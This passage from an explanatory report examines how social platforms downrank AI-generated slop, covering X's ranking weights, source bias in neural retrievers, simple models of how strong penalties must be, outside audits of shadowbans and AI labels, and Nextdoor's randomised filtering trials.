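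The weights also go out of date quickly. The weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December. Relative to a like, it fell from 86 times the weight to 79 times, because the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same months. Mick describes the change as a rising penalty, which is true in absolute terms. Nobody outside X can confirm that the platform runs the published code.

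### Do ranking models favour AI-written text?

A penalty has to overcome any advantage that ranking models give to AI-written items. Researchers call this advantage source bias, and most of the evidence for it comes from search. Neural retrieval models turn a query and each passage into lists of numbers, then pick the passages whose lists best match the query's. X finds posts from accounts a viewer doesn't follow in a similar way, but matches posts to the viewer instead of a query.

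Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrieval models on 14 datasets that paired human-written passages with AI-written versions of the same meaning, and measured which kind ranked in the top five. Five of the models were trained on passages that people had marked as relevant to a query, and these favoured the AI versions in nearly every dataset. The other eight showed no consistent preference.

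To test whether the training caused the preference for AI text, researchers took three of the models without a consistent preference and trained them on MS MARCO, a large collection of queries with relevant passages marked. All three shifted towards AI text. On a scale from −1 (all AI) to +1 (all human), the model Contriever went from +0.28 to +0.01 on one dataset. The AI passages were often shorter, but the preference remained after the researchers lengthened them.

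Xion and Nejdl (2026) had reached the same conclusion in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, using two datasets. On both, Contriever preferred human text before it was trained on MS MARCO and AI text afterwards.

The two papers disagree about what the models pick up. Huang and colleagues point out that passages marked as relevant tend to be more fluent and use more specific words. AI-written passages share both traits, so a model could learn to treat these traits as signs of relevance. Xion and Nejdl tested the fluency explanation and found that how predictable a passage was to the model matched its relevance little better than chance. Huang and colleagues' correlations are also tiny, at around −0.03 or weaker, so fluency probably explains only a small part of the bias. The claim that the bias comes from training is better supported.

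Applying the search findings to social feeds requires a further inference. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, mentions a study in which source bias grew when recommenders learned from AI-generated content. Probably, the system shows AI items more often, they collect more clicks, and the clicks train the next version. But unlike search models of this kind, feeds also learn from "not interested", so readers who dislike slop counteract this loop. I would not assume that the net effect on any particular platform favours AI.

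If a ranking model favors AI-written posts, light penalties could achieve very little. Suppose the model scores an AI-written post 10% higher than an equally good human one. A multiplier of 0.9 then brings the AI post to 99% of the human post's score, which roughly cancels the bias. A platform could also reduce the bias in the model itself. Huang and colleagues did this by balancing the training examples for fluency and similar traits, and separately by removing the part of the model's output that lines up with those traits.

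### Review

Users can review a platform's decision only if they know about it. LinkedIn has said it will privately notify members when their content reads as inauthentic because of heavy AI use. Substack lets authors dispute a detection result. X's "Under the Hood" page lets people who posted at least ten times in the past month download a file of the labels on their posts and account. The file may be incomplete, since Onyx Digital Intelligence found that X can give a zero score to a reply by a government or high-reputation account without attaching a label.

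Platforms also have trouble finding their own mistakes, because authors who don't notice a demotion don't complain about it. A demoted post gets few views, so the platform has little chance to learn that readers would have liked it. If the platform then trains its models on that weak engagement, the original mistake will look correct.

The standard remedy is a holdout, in which the platform does not downrank a random sample of flagged posts and watches how readers respond to them. X's code has the parts for this, including a field that links a label to an experiment and a mechanism that withholds a fixed share of posts from viewers. That share was set to zero in the August release.

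## How large must the cut in reach be to contain a flood?

To stop a single synthetic video from going viral, a platform may need to cut its reach by less than a fifth. But if nine in ten of the posts competing for a feed are synthetic, the platform may need to cut each one's reach by almost 99% to keep them to a tenth of what people see. Two simple models with invented numbers illustrate why the cuts differ so much. Published simulations support the models on some points and undermine them on others.

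### One post

A post's reproduction number, R, is the average number of further views that one view leads to, whether through reshares or because the ranking system responds to engagement. If a post starts with 1,000 views, the next round brings 1,000 × R views, the one after that 1,000 × R², and so on. When R is below 1, the rounds shrink and add up to:

total views = 1,000 / (1 − R)

With R at 0.8, the post ends up with 5,000 views. If the platform halves R to 0.4, the total falls by 67%, to about 1,670. Halving R has much less effect on posts that hardly spread. Cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 only lowers the total from 1,250 to about 1,110.

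When R is above 1, each round is bigger than the last, and the model predicts unlimited growth. The platform can stop this growth by bringing R below 1, which takes a cut of about 17% if R starts at 1.2. But a cut only slightly larger than that still leaves a long cascade. A 20% cut lowers R to 0.96 and gives a total of 25,000 views, while a 50% cut lowers R to 0.6 and gives 2,500.

The timing of a penalty matters as much as its strength. Suppose the post with an R of 1.2 goes through five rounds of sharing before the platform halves R. It will have had about 9,900 views by then and will end up with about 13,700, over five times as many as with an immediate penalty. Acting one round earlier would prevent about 3,100 of those views. Even deleting the post after the fifth round would leave it with about four times as many views as demoting it at the start. Penalties based on a classifier that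 scores posts at upload therefore have a large advantage over penalties triggered by user reports.

In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (2022), Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues built a more realistic model of the same kind and fitted it to about 10.5 million Twitter posts from 454 bursts of misinformation around the 2020 US election. In each five-minute step of the model, the number of new posts depends on how many followers the previous posters had, and attention fades over time.

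In one test they reduced every poster's follower count by a fixed percentage. This was meant to represent people sharing less after a prompt to think about accuracy, but in the model it is equivalent to a platform showing each post to fewer followers. The cascade formula comes close to their results if R is 0.78:

| Cut in each post's audience | Fall in total posts, Bak-Coleman and colleagues | Fall in total views, cascade formula with R = 0.78 |
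|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.2% | 15% |
| 10% | 26.4% | 26% |
| 20% | 40.3% | 41% |
| 40% | 55.6% | 59% |

I wouldn't read much into the match, because 0.78 is just the value that makes the first two rows agree, and the simulated figures have wide margins (18% to 34% for the 10% cut). But both models suggest that small cuts compound and that each further cut adds less.

In the same model, a "circuit breaker" that reduced virality by 10% four hours into a burst led to 45.3% fewer posts, compared with 55.6% fewer from deleting everything at that point. Virality is part of an exponent in this model, not a number of views. If the exponent is 5, a 10% cut lowers the expected posts in the next five minutes by 39%. A platform couldn't get the same result by showing posts to 10% fewer people.

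The circuit breaker's benefit was also much smaller when the platform acted on only a fifth of the bursts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues therefore favour combining mild measures. They simulated applying a circuit breaker to 5% of content, deleting a fifth of that content, cutting sharing by 10% and banning some accounts. Together these measures reduced posts by 53%.

The most detailed estimates for delay come from SimSoM, a simulated social network that Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics*. About 10,000 accounts post messages or reshare them from feeds that hold only 15 messages each. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) used SimSoM to test how quickly a platform has to delete illegal posts. With an average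 delay of under nine hours, deletion removed 95–100% of the illegal content. With an average delay of one day, views fell by only about 60%, and beyond 46 days deletion made no real difference.

These figures are for deletion, and downranking after the same delay should achieve less. They also show a larger effect than Bak-Coleman and colleagues found. In their study, deletion after four hours prevented only about half the posts, probably because they selected bursts of rapid growth, in which much of the spread happens within hours.

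### Thousands of posts

Someone who makes slop in bulk doesn't need any one item to go viral. If a platform cuts R from 0.8 to 0.4, a producer can get back to 5,000 views by posting three times as many videos. So every post can count as contained under the cascade model while the feed still fills with slop.

The other model covers competition for places in the feed. Let s be the share of candidate posts that are synthetic, and m the fraction of its normal weight that each synthetic post keeps after the penalty. If posts win places in proportion to their weight, then:

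synthetic share of the feed = ms / (ms + 1 − s)

| Synthetic share of candidates | Feed share if m = 0.1 | Feed share if m = 0.01 | m needed to keep the feed share to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 1% | 0.11 |
| 90% | 47% | 8% | 0.012 |
| 99% | 91% | 50% | 0.0011 |

A fixed penalty becomes less effective as the number of synthetic posts per human post rises. That ratio is 1 in the top row, 9 in the middle and 99 at the bottom. A penalty of m = 0.1 divides it by ten, so a tenfold increase in synthetic posts cancels out the penalty.

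Excluding synthetic posts has the same problem, because classifiers miss some of them. If the classifier misses a fraction q, the formula holds with q in place of m. If LinkedIn's 94% figure means that it misses 6% of slop, slop would take up about 6% of the feed when half the candidates are slop, but 35% when nine in ten are.

Demotion also works less well when the platform misses synthetic posts. If it misses 6% of them and cuts the weight of the rest to a tenth, synthetic posts keep about 15% of their normal weight on average. Harsher penalties can bring that down towards 6%, but only better detection can bring it lower.

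A platform could set a quota, such as two synthetic posts in every twenty shown, instead of choosing a penalty. The quota would hold however many synthetic posts arrived, but it wouldn't count those the classifier missed. The platform could also limit how much each account can post. In 2023, Amazon capped new titles on its self-publishing service at three a day per account (Zou and Xu, 2026, *After One-Click Video*).

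### Synthetic posts may start with an advantage

The formula assumes that a synthetic post would compete on equal terms if there were no penalty. Yu, Kim and Kim tested something close to this assumption in search (*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, 2026). For each of 1,000 queries, they gradually added AI-written articles to a pool of ten web pages. When half the pool was AI-written, AI articles took 68% of the top ten places if a standard keyword-matching formula ranked the pages and 76% if a language model did.

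In the feed-share formula, the AI articles had two to three times the weight of the web pages. If synthetic posts had double weight in a feed, a penalty of m = 0.1 would have the same effect as m = 0.2. When nine in ten candidates were synthetic, synthetic posts would then fill 64% of the feed instead of 47%.

Those articles were better than most slop. The generator built them from pages that already ranked highly, and an AI judge rated 67% of them factually correct, against 52% of the originals. When Yu and colleagues generated misleading clickbait, the language model kept nearly all of it out of the top ten, while the keyword formula gave it 14–24% of those places. So a good ranker can keep out much of the bad synthetic content without any AI penalty, but it may promote competent AI content.

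The advantage can also grow as a recommender learns from clicks on AI-written items. In *Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias in User, Data, and Recommender System*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024) found this in a simulation using Amazon product descriptions rewritten by language models. The language models were old, such as GPT-3.5, and product descriptions are very different from social posts. Still, a penalty that exactly offsets the advantage today may be too small after the ranking model is next trained.

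Producers can also use fake engagement to increase their reach. *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) simulated coordinated accounts that promoted 40 of 1,000 items. When the recommender ranked items by popularity, the campaign raised those items' share of ordinary users' recommendations by 47 percentage points on a music dataset and 14 points on a film dataset. The campaign made almost no difference when the recommender picked items at random.

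For 4% of the items to take 47% of the places, each must weigh more than twenty times as much as a normal item. A tenfold penalty would still leave each with about twice the weight of a normal item. The simulation had only 200 users, and Li and colleagues did not fit their behaviour to real data, so the exact numbers mean little. But the result suggests that a platform should discount suspicious engagement as well as demote the posts.

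Zou and Xu make the more basic objection that the flood also makes it harder for the platform to judge posts. Video platforms often show a new video to a small group of viewers and promote it to larger groups if it does well. In their toy model, the groups have 100, 500 and 2,500 viewers, 5% of new videos are good, and the total attention available for testing is fixed. As more mediocre videos arrive, each video gets fewer test viewers and luck plays a larger part in the results.

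The top group is almost all good content until the number of new videos has tripled. At ten times the original number, only about 12% of the top group is good, and at a hundred times, about 0.1%. If the extra videos are designed to do well in the tests, tripling the number lowers the good share to about 7%. All the parameters are invented. When Zou and Xu halved or doubled them one at a time, good content fell below half of the top group at anywhere from about three to forty times the original number.

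A platform saves test viewers' attention for other videos if it filters out synthetic ones before testing, but not if it tests them first and then demotes them. Zou and Xu doubt that filtering would be enough, because software can block videos below some minimum standard but can't easily pick out the best of those above it.

### Where the simple models fail

Every cascade eventually stops because its audience is finite. In the standard textbook model of an epidemic, an infection with an R of 1.2 dies out after reaching about 31% of the population, because fewer and fewer people are left to infect. With an R of 2.4, it reaches about 88%. If a post spread in the same way, halving its R from 2.4 to 1.2 would cut its audience by nearly two-thirds, but the post would still reach almost a third of the population.

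Truong, Lou and colleagues saw a similar saturation in SimSoM, where views grew more slowly than reshares. Low-quality messages with ten times as many reshares got only about six times as many views. By that ratio, cutting reshares by 90% would cut views by about 84%.

Saturation also limits what a platform can achieve by withdrawing amplification. *Simulating Strategies for Defense Against Brand-Targeted Online Disinformation* (2026) reports simulations in which mean exposure was 0.93 under high amplification and 0.78 under low amplification. Amplification made the most difference in networks where separate communities otherwise kept a story from spreading.

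The cascade model also treats each post in isolation, but when a post disappears, something else takes its place. Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues measured this in *If It Looks Like a User* (2026), using a version of SimSoM fitted to about 820,000 Italian posts and reshares about COVID-19 vaccines. In the simulation, they banned the five accounts that a detection method ranked as the worst spreaders of low-quality content. They compared the result with a simple estimate that deletes those accounts' activity from the record and assumes that everyone else behaves as before.

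With the two detection methods that worked, the real-time ban achieved 12% and 21% less than the simple estimate, because the remaining users reshared other low-quality posts instead. Verdolotti and colleagues leave downranking to future work, but the same thing could happen if a platform demoted some synthetic posts and others that its classifier had missed took their place. The loss could well be larger in a feed with a huge supply of near-identical slop, where a substitute is always available.

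The feed-share formula doesn't account for differences between users' feeds. An average synthetic share of 9% could mean 9% for everyone, or 50% for 18% of users and nothing for the rest. The platform might consider the flood contained in both cases, but the second would leave millions of people with feeds that are half synthetic. Those people may like the content, or they may have once clicked on it a few times.

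The damage also depends on how many fake accounts people follow. Truong, Lou and colleagues added about 500 fake accounts to SimSoM. When each user had a 1% chance of following any one of them, or about five fake accounts per user, the average quality of messages in users' feeds fell to just under 70% of normal, even if the fake accounts' posts got 32 times the exposure of other posts. When the chance was 10%, or about 50 fake accounts per user, quality fell by more than half without any extra exposure. Excluding the fake accounts from recommendations would do nothing in this model because all messages travel through follows. To limit accounts that already have followers, a platform has to demote their posts in followers' feeds too, or remove the accounts.

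Finally, posts differ in appeal, and a feed usually shows the highest-scoring ones instead of allocating places in proportion to weight. If all posts had the same score, even a 1% penalty would keep every synthetic post out of the feed until the human posts ran out. In reality, some synthetic posts score high enough to appear even after a large penalty, and a bigger flood contains more of them.

The result depends on how rare high scores are. If a score ten times as high is ten times as rare, the feed-share formula is exact for a penalty that multiplies scores. A penalty of m = 0.1 then leaves synthetic posts with 47% of the feed when they make up nine in ten candidates. If a score ten times as high is a hundred times as rare, the same penalty acts like m = 0.01 and they take 8%. If it is only about three times as rare, the penalty acts like m = 0.32 and they take 74%. A platform can check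 its own scores to see which case applies, but outsiders generally can't.

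## What can outside audits establish about downranking?

An audit is a systematic test of a platform's behaviour, from outside or with its cooperation. Outside auditors can't see a platform's ranking scores, so they have to infer what it downranks from what it shows. Outside audits have shown convincingly that Twitter hid some accounts from search. Auditors have had much more trouble proving that a platform pushed a post down the feed. Audits of AI-generated content have mostly measured things other than downranking, such as how much of it users see or how often platforms label it.

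### Looking for hidden accounts

Some restrictions leave a trace that anyone can check. If a search for a user's exact name brings up nothing, the platform has probably hidden the account. In April 2020, Le Merrer and colleagues checked more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles for three such traces: absence from the suggestions shown as people type a name, absence from search results, and posts replaced with a notice that the tweet was unavailable. These checks shouldn't produce false alarms, because anyone can confirm that the account or post is missing. But they miss restrictions that leave no trace, including ordinary demotion in the feed.

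The researchers started from four groups (random accounts, celebrities, members of the French parliament and accounts on a list of troll bots) and tested the networks of accounts around them. On average, Twitter was restricting 0.5% of accounts in the politicians' networks, 0.7% in the celebrities', 2.0% in the bots' and 2.3% in the random accounts'. The 2.0% figure covers all the accounts the bots interacted with, so it doesn't show how often Twitter restricted the bots themselves.

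Twitter had blamed bugs for some of these restrictions. If a bug struck users at random, restricted accounts would be spread evenly, but Le Merrer and colleagues found clusters. In the networks around the randomly sampled accounts, 17% of a restricted account's contacts were also restricted, against 2% of an unrestricted account's contacts. This is strong evidence against a random bug, but weaker evidence that Twitter intended every restriction, because a faulty spam filter could also misjudge whole groups of similar accounts.

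*Silenced on social media* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2023) used a sample better suited to estimating how common shadowbans were, testing about 25,000 US accounts several times in 2020 and 2021. Shadowbans were rare, more likely for accounts that behaved like bots, and less likely for verified or older accounts. A later poster from the project, *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?* (Jaidka, Churina and colleagues), reports that 6.2% of accounts were shadowbanned at least once. That is higher than any of the French team's averages, but it covers six rounds of tests over a year and includes a milder restriction, hiding replies behind a "Show more replies" button.

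Some of the patterns didn't last. Hashtags such as #Pride and #BLM were associated with bans in 2020 but not in 2021. Both studies also describe Twitter before Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, so they are poor evidence about X today.

Similar checks would probably miss LinkedIn's and Snapchat's newer rules, which keep affected posts visible to the author's existing audience. An auditor who looked up such a post would find it and might conclude that the platform had taken no action on it.

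### Comparing view counts

People who suspect a shadowban often look for a drop in their own engagement. This was the most common way of diagnosing one, at 44%, in a US survey cited in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026). Researchers have used the same method on a larger scale, comparing the views of two groups of posts and attributing the gap to the platform.

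Ibrahim and Girmay used this method to test the claim that TikTok suppresses one side of political disputes. They chose 67 accounts on opposing sides of three topics: US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, and Israel and Palestine. From 3 to 28 April 2026, they recorded the public counters on 2,753 of the accounts' videos every hour, for a total of 556,946 observations. They measured reach as views per thousand followers.

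Pooling the hourly readings on each topic made the evidence of suppression look overwhelming. Pro-Israel videos appeared to have more reach than pro-Palestinian ones, with a p-value of 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference. The p-value for the gap between pro-Trump and anti-Trump videos was too small for the software to represent.

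They then compared accounts by the median reach of each account's videos on the topic. The gaps were no longer statistically significant, with p-values of 0.81 for Israel and Palestine and 0.71 for Trump. In both cases, a randomly chosen account from the apparently favoured side had more reach than one from the other side at most about 54% of the time.

The first analysis went wrong mainly through pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated measurements of the same thing as independent evidence. A video's view count at 3 p.m. is nearly the same as at 2 p.m., so the second reading adds almost no information. Statisticians measure the problem with the design effect, the factor by which repetition inflates the sample:

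design effect = 1 + (readings per video − 1) × correlation between readings of the same video

The videos on the three topics had about 184 readings each, and the correlation between readings of the same video was 0.98, so the design effect was about 180. Dividing the 173,050 readings by 180 gives the equivalent of roughly 960 independent videos. Even this overstates the effective sample size, because the researchers assigned accounts, not videos, to the two sides. The Israel and Palestine comparison had only 25 accounts.

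Ibrahim and Girmay checked this by randomly shuffling the political labels among the accounts 3,000 times, which removed any real effect of politics. The pooled test still gave a significant result 95% of the time. The account-level test did so 4% of the time, close to the expected 5%.

The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to politics. The median pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the median pro-Israel one. Views don't rise in proportion to followers, so large accounts look suppressed on a per-follower measure. Pro-Palestinian accounts also posted mostly in Arabic. The researchers typically first recorded a pro-Israel video 128 hours after its upload, compared with less than an hour for a pro-Palestinian one.

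The audit does not rule out suppression by TikTok, because it had so few accounts that it could detect only big differences. Its 95% confidence intervals are wide enough that an account on the favoured side could have more reach than one on the other side about 75% of the time. By a common rule of thumb, the intervals exclude only large effects, although Ibrahim and Girmay report no evidence of "moderate-to-large" suppression. A separate analysis of individual videos, which adjusted for followers and age, is just as imprecise. It estimated that pro-Trump videos got about 2.3 times as many views as anti-Trump ones, with an interval from slightly fewer views to six times as many.

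The audit also can't rule out the demotion of single posts, as Ibrahim and Girmay acknowledge. If TikTok demoted one in ten of an account's videos, the account's median would hardly move, and the comparison would not detect the demotion. This is a serious limit for similar audits of AI downranking, because LinkedIn and Snapchat apply their rules to individual posts.

In *Revealing The Secret Power*, Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2026) were more willing to infer suppression from view counts. They analysed more than 40 million Twitter posts about the war in Ukraine and the 2024 US election, and scored each post's views relative to its author's popularity. The median score for posts with links to other websites was about eight times lower than for posts without links in the Ukraine data, and about four times lower in the election data. Automated accounts also scored lower. Galeazzi and colleagues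 attribute the gap between posts with and without links to the algorithm, though they accept that they can't establish the cause.

The gap on links is large and appears in both datasets, so a penalty is a reasonable guess. But readers may also be less interested in posts with links, and a ranking system that learns from readers would then show those posts less without any specific rule. The result for automated accounts is weaker evidence of a penalty. An account that posts a hundred times a day splits its followers' attention among a hundred posts, so each post gets few views per follower even if the platform treats it normally.

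Comparing similar accounts helps, but it can't always rule out explanations other than downranking. Galeazzi and colleagues compared the Russian state broadcaster RT with the similarly popular Kyiv Independent and found that RT's median score was about a twelfth as high. However, the EU had banned the distribution of RT in 2022, so some of its followers may have been unable to see its posts at all.

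### Counting what new users see

Another approach is to open a new account, scroll through its feed, and count the AI slop. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, published in June 2026, is the best-known recent example. Of the first 500 videos that TikTok showed a new account, Kapwing classified 294, or 59%, as AI slop. In the same test on YouTube Shorts, the count was 104, or 21%. Kapwing has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells video-making tools, but it published its method.

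Kapwing counted as slop any video that obviously used AI-generated visuals, along with low-quality compilations that had AI-written scripts and voiceovers. A carefully made AI film would therefore count. Someone also had to judge each video by eye, which misses AI content that looks real.

The bigger problem is that the TikTok figure comes from a single account. TikTok adapts the feed to what a user watches, and a person who pauses to work out whether a video is AI-generated may look interested in it. The 500 videos are therefore not independent, and the margin of error of about four percentage points for 500 independent draws doesn't apply. Together they are one observation of how TikTok treats a new user, so fifty accounts with ten videos each would give better evidence about new users in general.

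Even a perfect count of the AI content in a feed wouldn't show how much the platform had kept out. Under the feed-share formula from the previous section, if 59% of the videos competing for places were slop, a feed with 59% slop would mean that TikTok applied no penalty. If 90% were slop, the same feed would mean that TikTok had cut each slop video's weight to about a sixth of normal. Kapwing's result fits both cases. For the same reason, YouTube's lower figure could come from stricter ranking or from fewer AI uploads.

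Other counts cover different parts of a platform, which makes them hard to combine. In *AI Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), the research group AI Forensics examined search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of the top 30 results on TikTok contained AI imagery, and accounts that specialise in automated production had posted over 80% of it. The TikTok share is less than half of Kapwing's figure, but search results aren't the main feed, and the two counts are nearly a year apart.

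In *Agentic AI Accounts*, another AI Forensics report, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) followed 354 of these specialist accounts on TikTok from 13 August to 13 September 2025. The accounts use AI tools to mass-produce posts but, despite the name, a person may still be running them. Together, they had posted about 43,800 items and gathered more than 4.5 billion views. To find them, the researchers trained a feed to show AI content by watching AI videos to the end and skipping the others within five seconds.

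Sampling accounts from the feed is a good way to find successful AI accounts, but it can't show whether TikTok downranks unsuccessful ones, because a heavily downranked account would be unlikely to appear there. Within the sample, one account collected 98 million views in the month, while another posted 187 times and averaged about 1,300 views per post. The second account might have been downranked, or viewers might just have found its posts dull.

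The researchers also found that 68 of the 383 accounts they had identified were inaccessible by 13 November. They couldn't tell whether TikTok or the owners had removed them. Anyone who judges a policy by whether accounts disappear has the same problem.

Repeating the same count at intervals can at least show change. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, does this for misinformation on the main platforms in Europe. In *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, it reported that 24% of the misinformation posts in its TikTok sample contained AI-generated images or video, compared with 19% on YouTube and 7% on Facebook. The AI measure was new in that round, so it doesn't yet show a trend.

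### Testing whether platforms apply labels

A platform can't downrank content for being AI-generated unless it recognises the content as AI-generated. Audits of AI labels test this recognition more cleanly than view counts do, because the auditor makes the files and so knows their origin.

In October 2025 the online publication Indicator reported that five platforms had correctly labelled 169 of the 516 AI-generated posts it had put on them, or about a third. It ran a second audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten generators to four platforms, including X, and checked for labels after 24 hours. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61% (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026).

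| Platform | Share labelled, Indicator, March 2026 | Share labelled, Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| YouTube | About half | 63% |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

Instagram's jump from 14% to 82% may partly reflect real improvement, but the two audits used different files. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every OpenAI file in the March audit, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube failed to recognise Meta AI images that Instagram recognised. A platform's score therefore depends partly on which generators the auditor picks. Rijsbosch and colleagues had only eight uploads on YouTube, so a single file changes its score by more than 12 percentage points.

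Uploads like these are an easy test, because 15 of the 17 files in the September audit carried machine-readable marks, which people who want to hide a video's origin can often strip out. To see what happens to ordinary posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 posts from the four platforms by searching for terms such as "war", "flood" and "deepfake", and examined 500 by hand. Searches on political and other high-risk topics turned up 43 deepfakes, and the platforms' labelling systems had labelled only 14 of them (33%). With so few posts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 50%. It may also be lower than measured, because the most convincing deepfakes would have fooled the researchers too.

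A missing label doesn't prove that the platform failed to recognise the file. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who works on the C2PA provenance standard, told Indicator that platforms sometimes read provenance data for internal purposes without showing it to users. A platform could also use that data for ranking.

A label does not prove that the platform cut the post's reach. YouTube says that its AI labels don't affect recommendations, according to The Next Web. Rijsbosch and colleagues did not examine limits on visibility, and the deepfakes they found had a median of 160,000 views. They found these posts through the platforms' own recommendations, so their sample would tend to leave out any that the platforms had effectively downranked.

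Platforms' own filings offer some direct evidence of demotion. EU law makes platforms give users a statement of reasons when they restrict content, and a public database collects these statements. In *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, Sekwenz (2026) found about 153 million statements tagged "synthetic media" up to 28 April 2026. Around 130 million reported removals, 19 million demotions, and only 1.4 million labels.

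These numbers show that platforms do demote some of the material they tag this way. They don't show that a platform acted because the material was AI-generated, since a scam advert with a synthetic voice could carry the tag even if the platform acted against it for being a scam. They also aren't counts of distinct items or measures of lost views. Facebook filed more than three-quarters of the statements. Of the four platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues studied, only Instagram and X seemed to use the tag, so we can't infer what YouTube and TikTok demote from their absence.

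### What a credible audit of AI downranking would need

Ibrahim and Girmay recommend that auditors decide before testing which units to treat as independent, adjust for differences such as account size and language, fix the analysis plan in advance, and report the smallest effect they could have detected. They would reserve causal claims for randomised experiments on the platform. Outsiders can run a limited version of such an experiment, though none of the audits above did.

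An auditor could make several hundred clips with the same generator, remove the provenance data from a random half, and have volunteers each post one clip from their existing accounts. A platform might treat hundreds of new accounts as spam. The two halves should be alike on average apart from the provenance data, so if the clips that kept it got far fewer views from strangers, the data would be the likely cause.

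Viewers could cause part of the gap between marked and unmarked clips, because a mark can trigger a visible label and some studies have found that people engage less with labelled content. This matters less for a strict exclusion like Snapchat's, under which marked clips should get almost no views from recommendations. If the platform also recognised the unmarked clips as AI-generated by their appearance, it would penalise both sets, and the audit would understate the penalty.

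The audit would also need enough posts, because views vary widely. Suppose two-thirds of comparable posts get between one-seventh and seven times the typical number of views. An auditor would then need about 130 posts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a penalty that halves views, and around 5,700 in each for the same chance of detecting a 10% cut. So outsiders could realistically catch an exclusion or a heavy demotion, but would usually miss a light one.

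The audit's design also has to match the rule it tests. For LinkedIn, the auditor should compare generic posts with specific ones, and include generic posts that people wrote themselves. Otherwise the auditor can't tell a penalty on AI text from a penalty on generic text. For TikTok's setting that lets users see less AI content, the auditor should randomise viewers instead of posts, opening many accounts and changing the setting on a random half. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes using an AI model to operate all the accounts, which keeps the scrolling consistent. The researchers compare accounts that share a persona, so the model's biases should cancel out.

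When a platform announces a rule in advance, auditors can record the views of affected and unaffected accounts before and after the rule starts. They can also count uploads, which are often public, to see whether producers post less. Daily tracking like that of Stanusch and colleagues would work, as long as the auditors chose the accounts before the rule took effect and kept those that later failed in the sample.

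Limited access to data makes outside audits harder. Rijsbosch and colleagues had to scrape the platforms because the official research interfaces don't include AI labels, a gap for which they cite *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). Scraped view counts also don't show how many people the platform offered a post to, or whether those people follow its author.

An audit of reach also has to expose real people to the test material. Rijsbosch and colleagues deleted their uploads after 24 hours to limit this exposure, but an auditor who wants to measure views has to leave the posts up, so the clips should be harmless. The platform could measure the effect of downranking much more easily by running a holdout, in which some of the posts it has flagged are not downranked.

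## What do experiments and platform figures show about views, spread and posting?

Nextdoor, a neighborhood social network, has twice hidden offensive content from a random half of a large group of members and compared them with the other half, a test that outside auditors can't run. The trials covered ordinary members' posts and comments, not AI slop, and most of the good evidence on downranking also comes from offensive or false content. The evidence on AI slop in social feeds is much thinner, and the best-known figure comes from LinkedIn itself.

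### The Nextdoor trials

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports both trials, each with 100,000 members. Nextdoor built the filters and supplied the data, but the researchers controlled the analysis and the decision to publish.

In the 2022 trial, Nextdoor hid a comment under a post if at least one member had reported it as hurtful or harmful and a model predicted that the community's moderators would vote to remove it. Members could switch back to seeing every comment, but did so in less than 1% of the cases where they had the option. The filter cut views of offensive comments by only 12%.

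The filter did so little mainly because it acted only after someone reported a comment, and by then many other people may have seen it. It usually filtered comments within a week of posting, but 2% took longer. The researchers also counted every reported comment as offensive, including those that scored too low for the filter to hide, so even an instant filter would have missed some of them.

In the trial that began in November 2023, Nextdoor scored posts and comments almost as soon as members wrote them. It used Perspective, a free Google tool that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1, and hid from the test group's newsfeeds anything that scored 0.7 or more. It also withheld notifications that would have led members to the hidden items. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, and views of offensive comments by about 70%.

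Neither filter detectably changed how often members visited, how much they viewed or how much they posted. Members with the filter wrote as many offensive posts and comments as members without it. The only other difference was in the average toxicity of the comments people saw, which fell by 4.8% with the 2023 filter and 2.6% without it.

The result on visits is fairly precise. The published averages and standard deviations imply a margin of error of about 2% in the 2022 trial and 5% in the 2023 trial. The result on offensive commenting is much less precise because few members write such comments. In the 2023 trial, the average was about one offensive comment for every 500 members. The margin of error was about a third of the average in both trials, so a filter that cut offensive commenting by a quarter could easily have appeared to have no effect.

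The trials also can't test Zuckerberg's 2018 prediction that authors give up when they lose readers, because Nextdoor randomised the people who saw the content. The filter hid offensive posts from everyone in the test group, whoever wrote them, so offensive authors in the test and control groups lost about the same number of readers. The trials do show whether people write fewer offensive posts when they see fewer of them.

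The finding on timing should carry over to synthetic content, since people also have to see an AI-generated kitten before they can report it.

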